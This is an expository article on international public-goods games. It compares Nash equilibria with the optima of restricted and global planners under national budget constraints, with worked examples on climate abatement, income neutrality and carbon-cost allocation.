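# Nash Equilibria and Planner Optima in International Public-Goods Games with National Resource Constraints

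## What is compared when an equilibrium is set against a planner's optimum?

International public-goods games model countries that share something none of them controls alone, such as the climate or the fish in an ocean. Each country decides how much to consume, how much to pollute or harvest, and how much to spend on protecting the shared good, and it pays for these decisions out of its own resources. Economists use the models to compare the outcome when each government acts for its own country with the outcome a hypothetical planner would choose for the welfare of all countries. The gap between these outcomes depends heavily on what the planner may do, especially whether it may move resources between countries.

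### Public goods, public bads and shared stocks

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can keep others from enjoying. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. A public bad has the same properties but does harm. When air is polluted, for example, one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can opt out of breathing it.

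Greenhouse gases are a global public bad. A tonne of carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its warming effect does not depend on which country released it. The damage comes from the total quantity that has built up in the air, not just one year's emissions. That quantity is a shared stock, meaning one that all countries add to or draw from and that affects all of them. A fishery is also a shared stock, although its harvest is rival because a fish that one fleet lands is no longer available to the others. The size of the remaining stock still matters to every fleet, and a country that leaves fish in the sea to breed cannot reserve the offspring for its own boats.

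Abatement means the resources a country spends on cutting its emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. The country bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, and the rest goes to other countries whether or not they do anything in return. Nordhaus (2015) notes in *Climate Clubs* that most of the climate damage any country suffers originates abroad, and that most of the damage from its own emissions falls abroad. A large or badly exposed country keeps more of the benefit than others do, so even a wholly selfish government may have reason to abate a little.

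### Players, choices and budgets

The players are countries or blocs of countries, and the models simplify by treating each as a single decision-maker that pursues its own national welfare. Nordhaus explicitly leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted motives.

A convenient list of choices comes from Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, who model a "global north" and a "global south". Country $i$ chooses its consumption $C_i$, the amount $K_i$ of a dirty input that it puts into production, its abatement $B_i$, and its transfers $R_i$ to the other country. More of the dirty input means more output $Y_i$ and also more emissions. Everything has to come out of that output, which gives the national resource constraint:

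$$C_i + K_i + B_i + R_i \le Y_i$$

The constraint holds at every moment, so a country can neither borrow from abroad nor live on past savings.

In this model only the north makes transfers, and it transfers technology. One kind of transfer raises the south's productivity, and another makes the south's abatement more effective. The north gives up goods to make these transfers, but the south receives know-how, which it cannot consume or spend. If $R_i$ were cash and a planner could send it in either direction, separate national budgets would no longer restrict the planner.

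The last ingredient is welfare. Boucekkine and colleagues write country $i$'s lifetime welfare as

$$W_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left[u_i(C_i(t)) - \gamma_i\,(S(t) - \bar S)\right]dt$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of consumption, $S$ is the stock of greenhouse gases, $\bar S$ is its pre-industrial level, $\gamma_i$ is the country's vulnerability to the stock, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. Nordhaus uses a simpler measure of a country's welfare, in money, which is output minus abatement cost minus climate damage. The definitions below fit either version.

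### The three outcomes

Let $x_i$ stand for everything country $i$ chooses, $x_{-i}$ for everything the other countries choose, and $x$ for all the choices together.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices $x^N$ in which no country can do better by changing its own choice alone:

$$W_i(x_i^N, x_{-i}^N) \ge W_i(x_i, x_{-i}^N) \quad \text{for every country } i \text{ and every } x_i \text{ it can afford}$$

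In a Nash equilibrium, each country takes the others' behaviour as given and chooses what is best for itself. This doesn't require countries to be hostile or badly informed. They may still abate, since each has some interest of its own in a smaller pollution stock.

The restricted planner chooses for all countries at once and maximises the sum of their welfare, but has to balance every country's budget separately:

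$$x^R \text{ maximises } \sum_i W_i(x) \quad \text{subject to } C_i + K_i + B_i + R_i \le Y_i \text{ for each } i$$

The global planner maximises the same sum and faces only one budget, that of the world:

$$x^G \text{ maximises } \sum_i W_i(x) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i (C_i + K_i + B_i + R_i) \le \sum_i Y_i$$

Under the global planner, one country may consume more than it produces while another makes up the difference. Boucekkine and colleagues call this an extreme benchmark because it ignores transport costs and all other obstacles to moving goods and production across borders. They regard the restricted planner as more relevant. That planner can tell each country how much to abate but, technology transfers aside, cannot make one country pay for another's abatement. This is closer to what a treaty between states with separate budgets might do.

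Neither planner exists. Under the international order that Nordhaus traces to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, states are sovereign and no agreement binds a country without its consent. The two optima are therefore benchmarks, and a treaty that every country is free to refuse may fall short of both. "Optimum" here means only the highest value of the chosen sum. The sums above weight each country's welfare equally, and a planner who used unequal weights would generally choose a different outcome.

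The two planners have the same objective and differ only in their constraints, and from this alone the ranking of the three outcomes follows. Take any set of choices that balances every national budget. Adding the budgets together shows that it also balances the world budget, so whatever the restricted planner can do, the global planner can do too. The global planner's total can then never be lower, because copying the restricted planner is always possible. The same argument works one step down. If the equilibrium choices respect every national budget, the restricted planner could simply have picked them. Hence

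$$\sum_i W_i(x^G) \ge \sum_i W_i(x^R) \ge \sum_i W_i(x^N)$$

The second inequality is guaranteed only if the equilibrium is feasible for the restricted planner. It is feasible in the model of Boucekkine and colleagues, since countries in the game face the same budgets as the restricted planner, and a country that overspends gets a payoff of minus infinity. The condition can fail when a model lets countries lend to each other or send cash aid in the game but bars the restricted planner from using such transfers. The equilibrium might then score higher than the "optimum", and the apparent gain from acting alone would come entirely from the difference in constraints.

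The gap between the global planner's total and the equilibrium total has two parts. The loss from non-cooperation is the restricted planner's total minus the equilibrium total, which is what countries forgo by not coordinating within their own budgets. The loss from missing transfers is the global planner's total minus the restricted planner's. A study that compares the equilibrium only with the global planner's optimum measures only the sum of the two losses, so its result does not show how much countries would gain from coordination without transfers.

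### Measuring the gap

The most tangible measures are physical. Nordhaus compares emissions-control rates (the share of uncontrolled emissions that countries avoid) and carbon prices, with and without cooperation. Boucekkine and colleagues report the difference in final temperature between the equilibrium and the global planner's solution, in degrees and in per cent. These figures don't measure welfare losses. Welfare is almost flat near an optimum, so a small shortfall in abatement reduces it very little, but each further shortfall of the same size reduces it more than the one before. Ranking outcomes by total welfare also doesn't determine how they rank by emissions. A global planner who makes the world richer by moving production might emit more or less than the restricted planner, depending on the technology.

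The difference in summed welfare measures the loss directly, but its units are units of utility, which mean nothing to anyone outside the model. Economists therefore often convert it into equivalent consumption. They ask by what percentage every country's consumption would have to rise, at every date and with the stock left on its equilibrium path, for the equilibrium total to match the planner's. With logarithmic utility, $n$ countries and a plain sum, a welfare difference of $\Delta W$ corresponds to a proportional rise of

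$$\lambda = e^{\rho\,\Delta W/n} - 1$$

The size of the welfare gap still depends on how it is measured. Let $\lambda$ be the proportional increase in everyone's equilibrium consumption that would raise total utility to the planner's level. Under logarithmic utility, everyone could give up a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of their consumption at the planner's optimum before total utility fell to the equilibrium level, and this share is smaller than $\lambda$. The measure would also change if the extra consumption went only to poor countries or was given as an equal sum to each country.

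Computer scientists usually prefer a ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed measuring how much performance a network such as the internet loses because its users act selfishly by dividing the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest cost any coordinated solution could reach. They first called this the coordination ratio, and in the 2009 journal version the price of anarchy. For welfare instead of cost, the optimal total is divided by the equilibrium total, so that 1 means no loss and larger numbers mean greater loss.

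The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, which matters because a game can have several. Roughgarden and Tardos's textbook chapter *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2007) pairs it with the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium. The two are equal when there is only one equilibrium and can differ widely when there are many. Similarly, when the loss from non-cooperation is measured as a difference in welfare, several equilibria give a range of losses unless the report specifies which equilibrium it means.

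Roughgarden and Tardos restrict their ratios to objectives that are never negative, and recommend quantifying inefficiency where payoffs have a concrete meaning, such as money or delay. Logarithmic utility, which is common in climate economics, meets neither condition. It is negative when consumption is below one unit, and the unit is arbitrary. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars adds the same constant, $\ln 1000$, to every country's utility at every moment. This changes neither the countries' behaviour nor the planner's plan, and the difference between the planner's total and the equilibrium total stays the same. But the ratio of the totals can move towards 1, grow without limit as the equilibrium total approaches zero, or turn negative. A price of anarchy of 1.2 in such a model therefore does not indicate how large the loss is. Equivalent consumption avoids this problem because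 the constant cancels in $\Delta W$.

The same problem arises without logarithms. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) shows it for road traffic. If the same unavoidable stretch of road is added to every route, drivers choose exactly as before, but the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost moves closer to 1 as the stretch gets longer. The paper's remedy is to measure each person's saving relative to a reference point, such as the cost at which that person would stop travelling, and to take the ratio of savings. Countries cannot opt out of the shared climate, so the reference point would have to be something like a world with no abatement. It cannot be the equilibrium, because the equilibrium's saving relative to itself is zero and the ratio would require dividing by zero.

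Rescaling one player's utility distorts the comparison more than shifting it does. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) multiply one player's payoffs by three in a small two-player game. The equilibrium stays the same, but the price of anarchy rises from 3/2 to 13/8. In a planner's sum, this rescaling gives one country three times the weight, which can change the optimum and the welfare difference as well as the ratio. Using equivalent consumption does not solve this problem. Any summed measure of the gap assumes that welfare is comparable across countries.

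### A higher total and a gain for every country

Total welfare can be higher at a planner's optimum than at the equilibrium even if some countries are worse off. Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum is therefore not necessarily a Pareto improvement, which is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models some countries that suffer no climate damage. Acting alone, such a country does not cut its emissions. Under full cooperation, it cuts by the same absolute amount as every other country. It bears a cost but gains nothing from lower emissions, so it loses unless the others pay it. The formulas also imply that a vulnerable country may cut less under cooperation than it would alone, even though total cuts are larger, because other countries share the work.

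Less extreme differences between countries can have a similar effect. Boucekkine and colleagues cite 1994 simulations by Tahvonen in which cooperation, with every region weighted equally, benefited developing countries but left developed ones worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. A global planner can compensate losers, but because it maximizes the sum, it does so only where compensation raises the sum. A restricted planner cannot make cash payments.

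Separate figures for each country show losses that a total can hide. For games that unfold over time, *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (2011) defines a "price of cooperation" for each player. This is the player's highest cost in any equilibrium when players give some weight to one another's costs, divided by its highest cost in any equilibrium when they do not. A value above 1 means that cooperation raises the player's worst-case equilibrium cost, even if the group as a whole gains.

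## Why do countries acting alone provide too little and consume too much?

The simplest version of the game lasts one period. Country $i$ divides its resources $Y_i$ between its own consumption $C_i$ and a contribution $B_i$ to a public good such as abatement. Its welfare $u_i(C_i, B)$ depends on its consumption and on the total that all $n$ countries contribute, $B = B_1 + \dots + B_n$. This version leaves out the dirty input, the transfers and the build-up of a stock over time, because the basic mechanism works without them.

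### Each country stops too early

Suppose a country considers contributing one more unit. The cost is one unit of its own consumption. The benefit is the amount of consumption it would willingly give up for one more unit of the public good:

$$MB_i = \frac{\partial u_i/\partial B}{\partial u_i/\partial C_i}$$

The marginal benefit $MB_i$ is the amount of its own consumption that country $i$ would give up for one more unit of the public good. The stricter term is the marginal rate of substitution. The country keeps contributing while $MB_i$ is above 1 and stops when $MB_i = 1$. If $MB_i$ is below 1 before it has contributed anything, it contributes nothing.

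For a planner the same unit still costs one unit of consumption, but every country enjoys it. The planner therefore stops only when the marginal benefits of all countries together have fallen to the cost:

$$\sum_i MB_i = 1$$

This is Samuelson's rule, which Paul Samuelson published in 1954. The global planner maximises $\sum_i u_i(C_i, B)$ subject to one world budget. The planner shares out consumption until an extra unit adds the same welfare $\lambda$ in every country, so $\partial u_i/\partial C_i = \lambda$. An extra unit of the public good adds $\sum_i \partial u_i/\partial B$ to total welfare, which also equals $\lambda$ at the optimum. Dividing the second condition by the first gives the rule. The same rule holds for the restricted planner as long as every country contributes something under the plan.

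The rule can be derived without adding up welfare. The textbook chapter *Public Goods* does this for two consumers by looking for allocations at which neither can gain unless the other loses. Many allocations meet this condition, and some are much better for one consumer than for the other. Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson needed a separate ethical ranking to pick the best of them, and did not think supplying one was part of an economist's scientific task.

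In an equilibrium where every country contributes, each country's marginal benefit $MB_i$ equals the marginal cost of 1, so the marginal benefits sum to $n$. With ten countries, the next unit of abatement would be worth ten times its cost to the group as a whole, but no country provides it.

Consuming too much is the same error seen from the other side of the budget. Adding up the national budgets gives

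$$\sum_i C_i + B = \sum_i Y_i$$

The world's total resources are fixed, so each unit missing from the public good adds one unit to total world consumption. This need not mean that every country consumes too much, since a poor country may well consume less in equilibrium than a global planner would give it.

### Equal countries with 100 units each

Let each of $n$ countries have 100 units and the payoff $\ln C_i + \ln B$. The marginal benefit is then $C_i/B$, so a contributing country sets its consumption equal to the total contribution, $C_i = B$. Putting this into the world budget gives $nB + B = 100n$, or

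$$B^N = \frac{100n}{n+1}$$

Samuelson's rule requires $\sum_i C_i/B = 1$, so the planner spends half of the world's resources, $50n$, on the public good, and each country consumes 50. In equilibrium, countries provide a fraction $2/(n+1)$ of the planner's total.

| Countries | Total contributions, equilibrium | Total contributions, planner | Consumption per country, equilibrium | Consumption per country, planner | Loss in equivalent consumption |
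|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 83.3 | 250 | 83.3 | 50 | 80% |
| 10 | 90.9 | 500 | 90.9 | 50 | 202.5% |

Adding countries hardly raises the equilibrium total, which stays below 100, the resources of a single country. The loss in equivalent consumption is $(n-1)^2/4n$, all of it from non-cooperation. Because the countries are identical, a planner has no reason to move resources between them, so both planners choose the same plan.

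The countries cannot reach the planner's outcome just by agreeing that it is better. When the others give $B_{-i}$ in total, country $i$'s best reply is

$$B_i = \frac{100 - B_{-i}}{2}$$

as long as this is positive. Each unit from abroad makes the country cut its own contribution by half a unit. Say two countries promise the planner's 50 each and one keeps its word. The other does best by giving 25, which leaves it with 75 units of consumption and 75 of the public good. That is worth as much to it as 12.5 per cent more consumption under the original plan. The country that kept its promise has 50 and 75, and is worse off than if neither had promised anything.

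The example makes the public good implausibly valuable, since few governments would spend half of world output on abatement. Multiplying $\ln B$ by a weight $a$ corrects this, and the equilibrium then provides the fraction $(1+a)/(n+a)$ of the optimum. With $a = 0.05$, the planner spends just under 5 per cent of resources on the public good. Ten countries acting alone provide only about a tenth of the optimal amount, but the loss in equivalent consumption falls from 202.5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

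### Moving income between contributors changes nothing

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that moving income between countries does not change total contributions as long as everyone involved is a contributor. This holds even if the income moves to a country that cares more about the public good.

The proof takes three steps. First, a contributor's condition $MB_i = 1$ ties its consumption to the total $B$, so that $C_i = \varphi_i(B)$ for some function $\varphi_i$ that reflects the country's tastes. Its income does not appear in this function. Second, adding up the contributors' budgets gives

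$$\sum_i Y_i - B = \sum_i \varphi_i(B)$$

The equilibrium condition contains only total income, so the equilibrium $B$ doesn't depend on how the countries divide that income. If $B$ is unchanged, every country's consumption is unchanged too. If 20 units of income move from one country to another, the recipient must therefore put all 20 into the public good, and the other country must give 20 less. This holds even if the countries have different tastes.

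If two countries have incomes of 120 and 80 instead of 100 each, the world budget is still 200, so total contributions are still 66.7 and each country still consumes 66.7. The richer country contributes 53.3 and the poorer 13.3. This difference of 40 offsets the income gap, leaving the two countries equally well off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) show in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that this equality holds among contributors whenever they have the same preferences.

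Cash aid between two contributing countries therefore achieves nothing in this model. Neither does a small common fund. If an international agency takes 10 units from each of two equal countries and spends them on the public good, each country cuts its own contribution by 10. The total rises only when the levy on each country exceeds the 33.3 units it would have given anyway.

A laboratory experiment in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* fits the theorem's prediction about total contributions. Unexpected transfers between group members did not affect the total, whether they made incomes more equal or less. However, participants adjusted their own contributions by less than the equilibrium predicts, so the result does not confirm the theorem's account of how each person responds.

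### Where neutrality stops

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended Warr's result to transfers that change who contributes. The equilibrium is unique under weak assumptions. Small redistributions among contributors do not change the total contribution, but larger ones can change it by making a country stop contributing. A country can offset a loss of income only by cutting its own contribution, so it cannot offset a loss larger than that contribution. In the two-country example, each country gives 33.3 when incomes are equal, so neutrality holds until the poorer country's income falls to 66.7.

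If the poorer country's income falls below 66.7, it could consume as much as before only by making a negative contribution, so it gives nothing and consumes its whole income. The richer country is now the only contributor and splits its income evenly between consumption and the public good. With incomes of 140 and 60, the richer country contributes 70 and consumes 70, while the poorer country consumes 60. Total contributions have risen from 66.7 to 70. Past the threshold, every unit of income that moves from the poorer country to the richer one adds half a unit to the public good.

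The two countries' total welfare in equilibrium is highest when one has an income of 150 and the other 50. This split closes about 28 per cent of the welfare gap between the equal-income equilibrium and the planner's optimum. Itaya, de Meza and Myles proved the general result in 1997, as Faias and colleagues report: an equal distribution of income does not maximise total welfare when contributions are voluntary. But the poorer country is worse off than under equal incomes, by the equivalent of a 16 per cent cut in its consumption. Inequality raises total welfare here only because nobody can make the countries contribute more, so a planner who can do that does not need it. The two planners start to disagree at still wider gaps, such as 170 and 30.

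With more countries, even the poor can gain from giving money to the rich, as Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000. Suppose one country has 200 and three others have 80 each. Only the rich country contributes to the public good, and it gives 100. If each poor country gives it one unit, the rich country's income rises by 3 and its contribution by 1.5. Each poor country values another unit of the public good at 0.8 units of consumption, so it gains about 1.2 for the 1 it paid. None of them would do this alone, because one unit would add only half a unit of the public good, worth 0.4 to the giver. The poor countries therefore have to act together, so they face the original cooperation problem again.

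### What else breaks neutrality

The theorem assumes that a unit of resources buys the same amount of the public good everywhere. In practice, abatement costs differ between countries, so the distribution of resources between them matters. *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials* (Ihori, 1996) finds that a highly productive country does not necessarily enjoy high welfare. In the logarithmic example, suppose two countries have 100 units of resources each, and one unit produces 1 unit of the public good in the first country and 1.25 in the second. The equilibrium total is 75 units of the public good. The first country spends 25 and consumes 75, while the second spends 40 and consumes 60. The second country gives more because its resources produce more of the public good, and the first free-rides on that contribution.

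If the first country transfers 10 units to the second, total contributions rise to 75.8 and both countries consume more. The donor can consume more because it cuts its own contribution by more than it gave away. Ley proved in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision* that such transfers benefit everyone for any number of countries, provided that the donor and the recipient both contribute and productivity does not fall as a country contributes more. If this described climate policy, selfish governments would voluntarily pay for abatement wherever it was cheapest.

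Constant returns probably don't describe climate policy very well, because the cheapest emission cuts come first and later ones cost more. In Ley's counterexample, one country has diminishing returns and so little wealth that it is the more productive at the margin. A transfer to it still leaves the other country worse off, because the recipient's advantage shrinks as it expands. Ley also doubts that cash would do much for a country such as India, which in 1997 was probably contributing nothing and would need a large transfer before it started. He thought it more promising to transfer technology that lowers emissions for a given output, which is also the kind of transfer that Boucekkine and colleagues allow.

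*Country size and the voluntary provision of international public goods* (Boadway and Hayashi, 1999) studies differences in population. Such differences alone leave income transfers between contributors neutral. A government that adds up its citizens' welfare has different preferences from one with fewer citizens, and Warr's proof allows preferences to differ. But living standards are no longer equal. In the logarithmic example, the countries' *total* consumption is equal, so consumption per head is lower in the more populous country.

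Redrawing borders also changes how much of the public good is provided. If the world has 200 units of resources, two countries with 100 each provide 66.7 units of the public good, but four with 50 each provide only 40. A country counts the benefits to all its own citizens, and splitting it up turns some of them into foreigners whose benefits it no longer counts.

*Private benefits from giving.* Neutrality also assumes that countries don't care who contributes, but they often do. Burning less coal slows global warming and cleans the air at home, and a country gets the cleaner air only from its own cuts. Similarly, people who give to charity may enjoy giving itself, a feeling the economist James Andreoni called a warm glow. A country that loses 20 units of income will therefore be reluctant to cut its contribution by the full 20, because it would also lose some of the local benefit. In Faias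 and colleagues' summary of Andreoni's 1989 result, a transfer raises total contributions if and only if the recipient is more altruistic than the person who loses income, meaning that the recipient cares relatively more about the total and less about having given. Private benefits reduce the shortfall but don't remove it, because each country still ignores what its abatement does for the others.

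A country large enough to affect world prices may take that effect into account when it decides how much to contribute. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality then fails even if all countries are identical. Neutrality can still hold when there are several public goods. Suppose country 1 contributes only to climate protection, country 3 only to disease control, and country 2 to both. If income moves from country 1 to country 3, country 1 cuts its climate spending, country 2 shifts money from disease control to climate protection, and country 3 makes up the shortfall in disease control. Cornes and Itaya proved in 2010 that neutrality survives as long as links of this kind connect the countries.

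### Do small countries free-ride on large ones?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large members of a group carry a disproportionate share of the cost of a public good, and that small members exploit them. He and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO the following year. *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) proves the claim for countries that differ only in income. All contributors consume the same amount $C$, so a contributor with income $Y_i$ gives $Y_i - C$, which is the share $1 - C/Y_i$ of its income. Both the amount and the share rise with income.

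In the two-country example, where incomes are 120 and 80, the richer country also gives a larger share of its income, 44 per cent against the poorer country's 17 per cent. With three countries whose incomes are 100, 200 and 300, the contributions are 0, 33.3 and 133.3. "Exploitation" is an odd word for this, because the two contributors end up equally well off and the country that pays nothing is the worst off.

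The word fits better when "large" means populous. Suppose two countries both have an income of 50 units per head, but one has three people and the other has one. Their national incomes are 150 and 50, so only the large country contributes. It spends 75 on the public good, which leaves its people with 25 each. The one person in the small country keeps all 50 and enjoys the same public good.

Olson's claim depends on countries being alike in everything but size. Buchholz and Sandler construct cases in which the burden falls more heavily on poorer countries. If incomes are still 100, 200 and 300, but the poorest country gives the public good a weight of 1, the middle one 1/3 and the richest 1/6, they contribute 40, 20 and 0 respectively. A poor country on a low-lying coast and a rich one with a cool climate might be in roughly this position. Differences in productivity can have the same effect.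 If the poorest country is six times as productive as the richest, and the middle one is twice as productive as the richest, the poorest spends 44 per cent of its income on the public good and the richest spends nothing.

One response is to redefine size. Shrestha and Feehan (2003), in *Contributions to International Public Goods and the Notion of Country Size*, adjust national income for how much the country wants the public good. Contributors are then always larger than free riders, but a larger contributor does not necessarily give more than a smaller one. This preserves part of Olson's claim, but a country's adjusted size does not appear in the national accounts.

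Controlling emissions also differs from paying into a fund, because a country helps by limiting the damage it does itself. Vicary (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a public good in an international commons*, finds some association between size and effort here too, with larger countries doing more to control emissions. Important differences from the standard model remain, however.

The favourable position of poor contributors can make an efficient agreement harder to reach. One proposal is the Lindahl equilibrium, in which each country pays a share of the cost equal to its marginal benefit. The shares add up to one, so Samuelson's rule holds. With incomes of 120 and 80, each country would pay half its income and the public good would rise from 66.7 to 100. But the poorer country's consumption would fall from 66.7 to 40, leaving it worse off overall by the equivalent of 10 per cent of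 its consumption. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) show that everyone gains from the Lindahl equilibrium if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. In the two-country example, the poorer country gains only if it has at least 88.9 of the 200 units. With ten contributors sharing 1,000 units, all ten gain, because acting alone leaves them so far short of the optimum.

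## What changes when a planner cannot move resources between countries?

Country $i$'s payoff is still $\ln C_i + \ln B$. When the two countries have 120 and 80 units of resources, a planner who can move resources between them chooses the same plan as one who cannot. When they have 170 and 30 units, the two planners choose different plans, and the gap between equilibrium and optimum then has two sources.

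### A rich country and a poor one

Acting alone, the rich country keeps 85 units for itself and puts 85 into the public good. The poor country gives nothing, because another unit of the public good would be worth about 0.35 units of consumption to it and would require giving up a full unit.

The restricted planner asks the poor country for nothing either, because its 30 units of consumption are too valuable to give up. The only decision left is how much of the rich country's 170 units to spend on the public good. The planner maximises

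$$\ln(170 - B) + \ln 30 + 2\ln B$$

where the 2 appears because both countries enjoy $B$. The answer is 113.3 units, two thirds of the rich country's resources. The global planner has a single budget of 200 units, spends half of it on the public good and gives each country 50 units to consume. Since the poor country has only 30 units of its own, it receives 20 from the rich one.

| | Equilibrium | Restricted planner | Global planner |
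|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country's consumption | 85 | 56.7 | 50 |
| Poor country's consumption | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Public good | 85 | 113.3 | 100 |
| Summed welfare | 16.729 | 16.899 | 17.034 |

Summed welfare is 0.305 higher at the global planner's optimum than in equilibrium. Coordination within separate national budgets achieves 0.170 of that gain, so non-cooperation accounts for about 56 per cent of the welfare loss in equilibrium. The lack of transfers between countries accounts for the other 0.135, or 44 per cent. In equivalent consumption, coordination is worth 8.9 per cent and transfers a further 7.0 per cent. However, the rich country is worse off under either planner than in equilibrium.

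Without transfers between countries, the best plan provides 28 more units than the equilibrium. Comparing the equilibrium only with the global planner's optimum, which allows transfers, would put the shortfall at 15 units.

The restricted planner spends more on the public good than the global planner because it cannot send the rich country's resources to the poor country instead. Suppose the restricted planner stopped at 100 units. The rich country would still consume 70, so giving up one more unit would lower its welfare by 1/70, or about 0.014. The extra unit of the public good would raise welfare across the two countries by 2/100, or 0.020, so the restricted planner provides more. The global planner sends 20 units to the poor country, which leaves the rich one with 50. At 100 units of the public good, giving up one more unit of consumption would lower welfare by 1/50, or 0.020, which equals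 the gain, so the global planner stops there.

The restricted planner can help the poor country only through the public good, which is a wasteful way to do it. At 113.3 units, another unit adds 0.018 to total welfare, and half of that gain goes to the rich country. The same unit would add 0.033 if the poor country could consume it instead.

Samuelson's rule also fails here, because the poor country contributes nothing under the plan. The marginal benefits are 0.5 for the rich country and 0.26 for the poor one, which add up to 0.76 instead of 1. Providing one unit less of the public good would free one unit of consumption, and compensating both countries for the loss would take only 0.76 of it. Both could therefore gain, but the poor country's share would have to come from the rich country's budget, and the restricted planner cannot transfer it.

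The restricted planner could satisfy Samuelson's rule by providing 100 units and leaving the countries with 70 and 30 to consume. No rearrangement of the world's resources could then benefit one country without harming the other, but summed welfare would be 16.860, less than the 16.899 of the wasteful plan. *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024) describes the general case of a rich north and a poor south. Without transfers, the frontier of welfare combinations the two regions can reach moves inward everywhere except at one point. A planner with Negishi weights, which remove any gain from redistribution, would choose that point, while a planner who counts everybody equally will usually prefer another.

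### When separate budgets cost nothing

When national incomes are 120 and 80, the planner who can move resources between countries and the one who cannot both provide 100 units of the public good and let each country consume 50. No transfer is needed because the rich country contributes 70 and the poor one 30, which offsets the difference of 40 in their incomes. The whole welfare loss, 12.5 per cent in equivalent consumption, therefore comes from non-cooperation.

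Unequal contributions can replace a transfer only while the planner can still reduce the poor country's contribution. Once that country's income falls to the amount the global planner would have it consume, its contribution is zero. In this example, that happens at an income of 50 units, half the average.

When the world spends less on the public good, separate budgets restrict the planner at smaller income gaps. With the more realistic weight of 0.05 on $\ln B$, the global planner wants each country to consume about 95 units, so the restriction takes effect once the poor country's income is more than about 5 per cent below the average. With incomes of 170 and 30, the equilibrium provides 8.1 units of the public good, the restricted planner 15.5 and the global planner 9.5. The lack of transfers accounts for 97 per cent of the total loss.

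Most of that loss comes from inequality between countries and has little to do with the public good. Without a public good, a global planner who weighted countries equally would still even out their consumption, and summed welfare would rise by 0.673. A large loss from missing transfers may therefore mean only that countries are very unequal, so it is not evidence that they manage their shared stock badly.

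### How far should each country cut?

So far we have assumed that a unit of the public good costs the same everywhere. In practice, abatement gets more expensive as a country cuts more, and a planner has to decide how much each country should cut. The usual answer is to equalise marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne, across countries. If one country is making cuts at 200 dollars a tonne while another could still cut for 20, moving one tonne of abatement to the second country saves 180 dollars. A single worldwide carbon price would equalise these costs, since emitters make every cut that is cheaper than the price.

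Chichilnisky and Heal showed in *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?* (1994) that this answer depends on transfers, and they reprinted the proof in their book *Environmental Markets* (2000). Suppose country $i$ cuts its emissions by $A_i$ tonnes at a cost of $B_i(A_i)$, so that it consumes $C_i = Y_i - B_i(A_i)$. Its welfare $u_i(C_i, A)$ depends on its consumption and on the world's total cuts $A$. Let $MAC_i$ be its marginal abatement cost and $w_i$ the weight the planner gives its welfare.

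One more tonne of cuts in country $i$ reduces its consumption by $MAC_i$. In the planner's sum, this costs $w_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial C_i} MAC_i$. The benefit goes to all countries and is the same wherever the cut takes place. If every country makes some cuts, the restricted planner therefore chooses them so that

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial C_i}\,MAC_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial A} \quad \text{for every country } i$$

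The right-hand side is the same for all countries, so the left-hand side must be too. The planner equalises the welfare each country loses by abating its last tonne, but the cost of that tonne in money can differ. A dollar matters more to a poor country, so the poor country should stop at a lower marginal abatement cost.

If the planner can also move consumption between countries, it does so until $w_i \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial C_i}$ is the same in every country. That term then cancels from the condition for the optimum, so marginal abatement costs are equal across countries. Without transfers, they are equal only if the planner chooses weights that make the term equal, as Negishi weights do.

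With logarithmic utility and equal weights, marginal utility is $1/C_i$, so marginal abatement costs are proportional to consumption:

$$\frac{MAC_i}{MAC_j} = \frac{C_i}{C_j}$$

If the rich country's income is ten times the poor country's, and abatement takes only a small part of either, the rich country's marginal abatement cost should be about ten times as high. If the countries' populations differ, the comparison uses consumption per head instead of total consumption. The gap in marginal cost is wider if marginal utility falls faster as consumption rises. If marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, a tenfold gap in consumption justifies a hundredfold gap in marginal cost.

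Chichilnisky and Heal work through a case in which tonnes cut grow with the square root of spending, which makes marginal cost proportional to the tonnes already cut. Under logarithmic utility, a country with the same technology as another but ten times the consumption should cut ten times as many tonnes. It would spend a hundred times as much, which is ten times as large a share of its consumption.

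The condition also implies that a restricted planner can provide less of the public good than a global one. Consider the original payoff and incomes of 170 and 30, but with a unit of the public good costing 10 in the rich country and 1 in the poor one. The restricted planner has the rich country spend 52.5 to produce 5.25 units and the poor country spend 18.25 to produce 18.25 units. They consume 117.5 and 11.75, a ratio of ten to one that matches the ratio of their costs. Total provision is 23.5 units, whereas a global planner would send resources to the poor country and produce 100 units there. In the earlier example, the restricted planner used the public good as a substitute for aid. Here, it cannot spend the rich country's money in the poor country, where abatement is cheaper.

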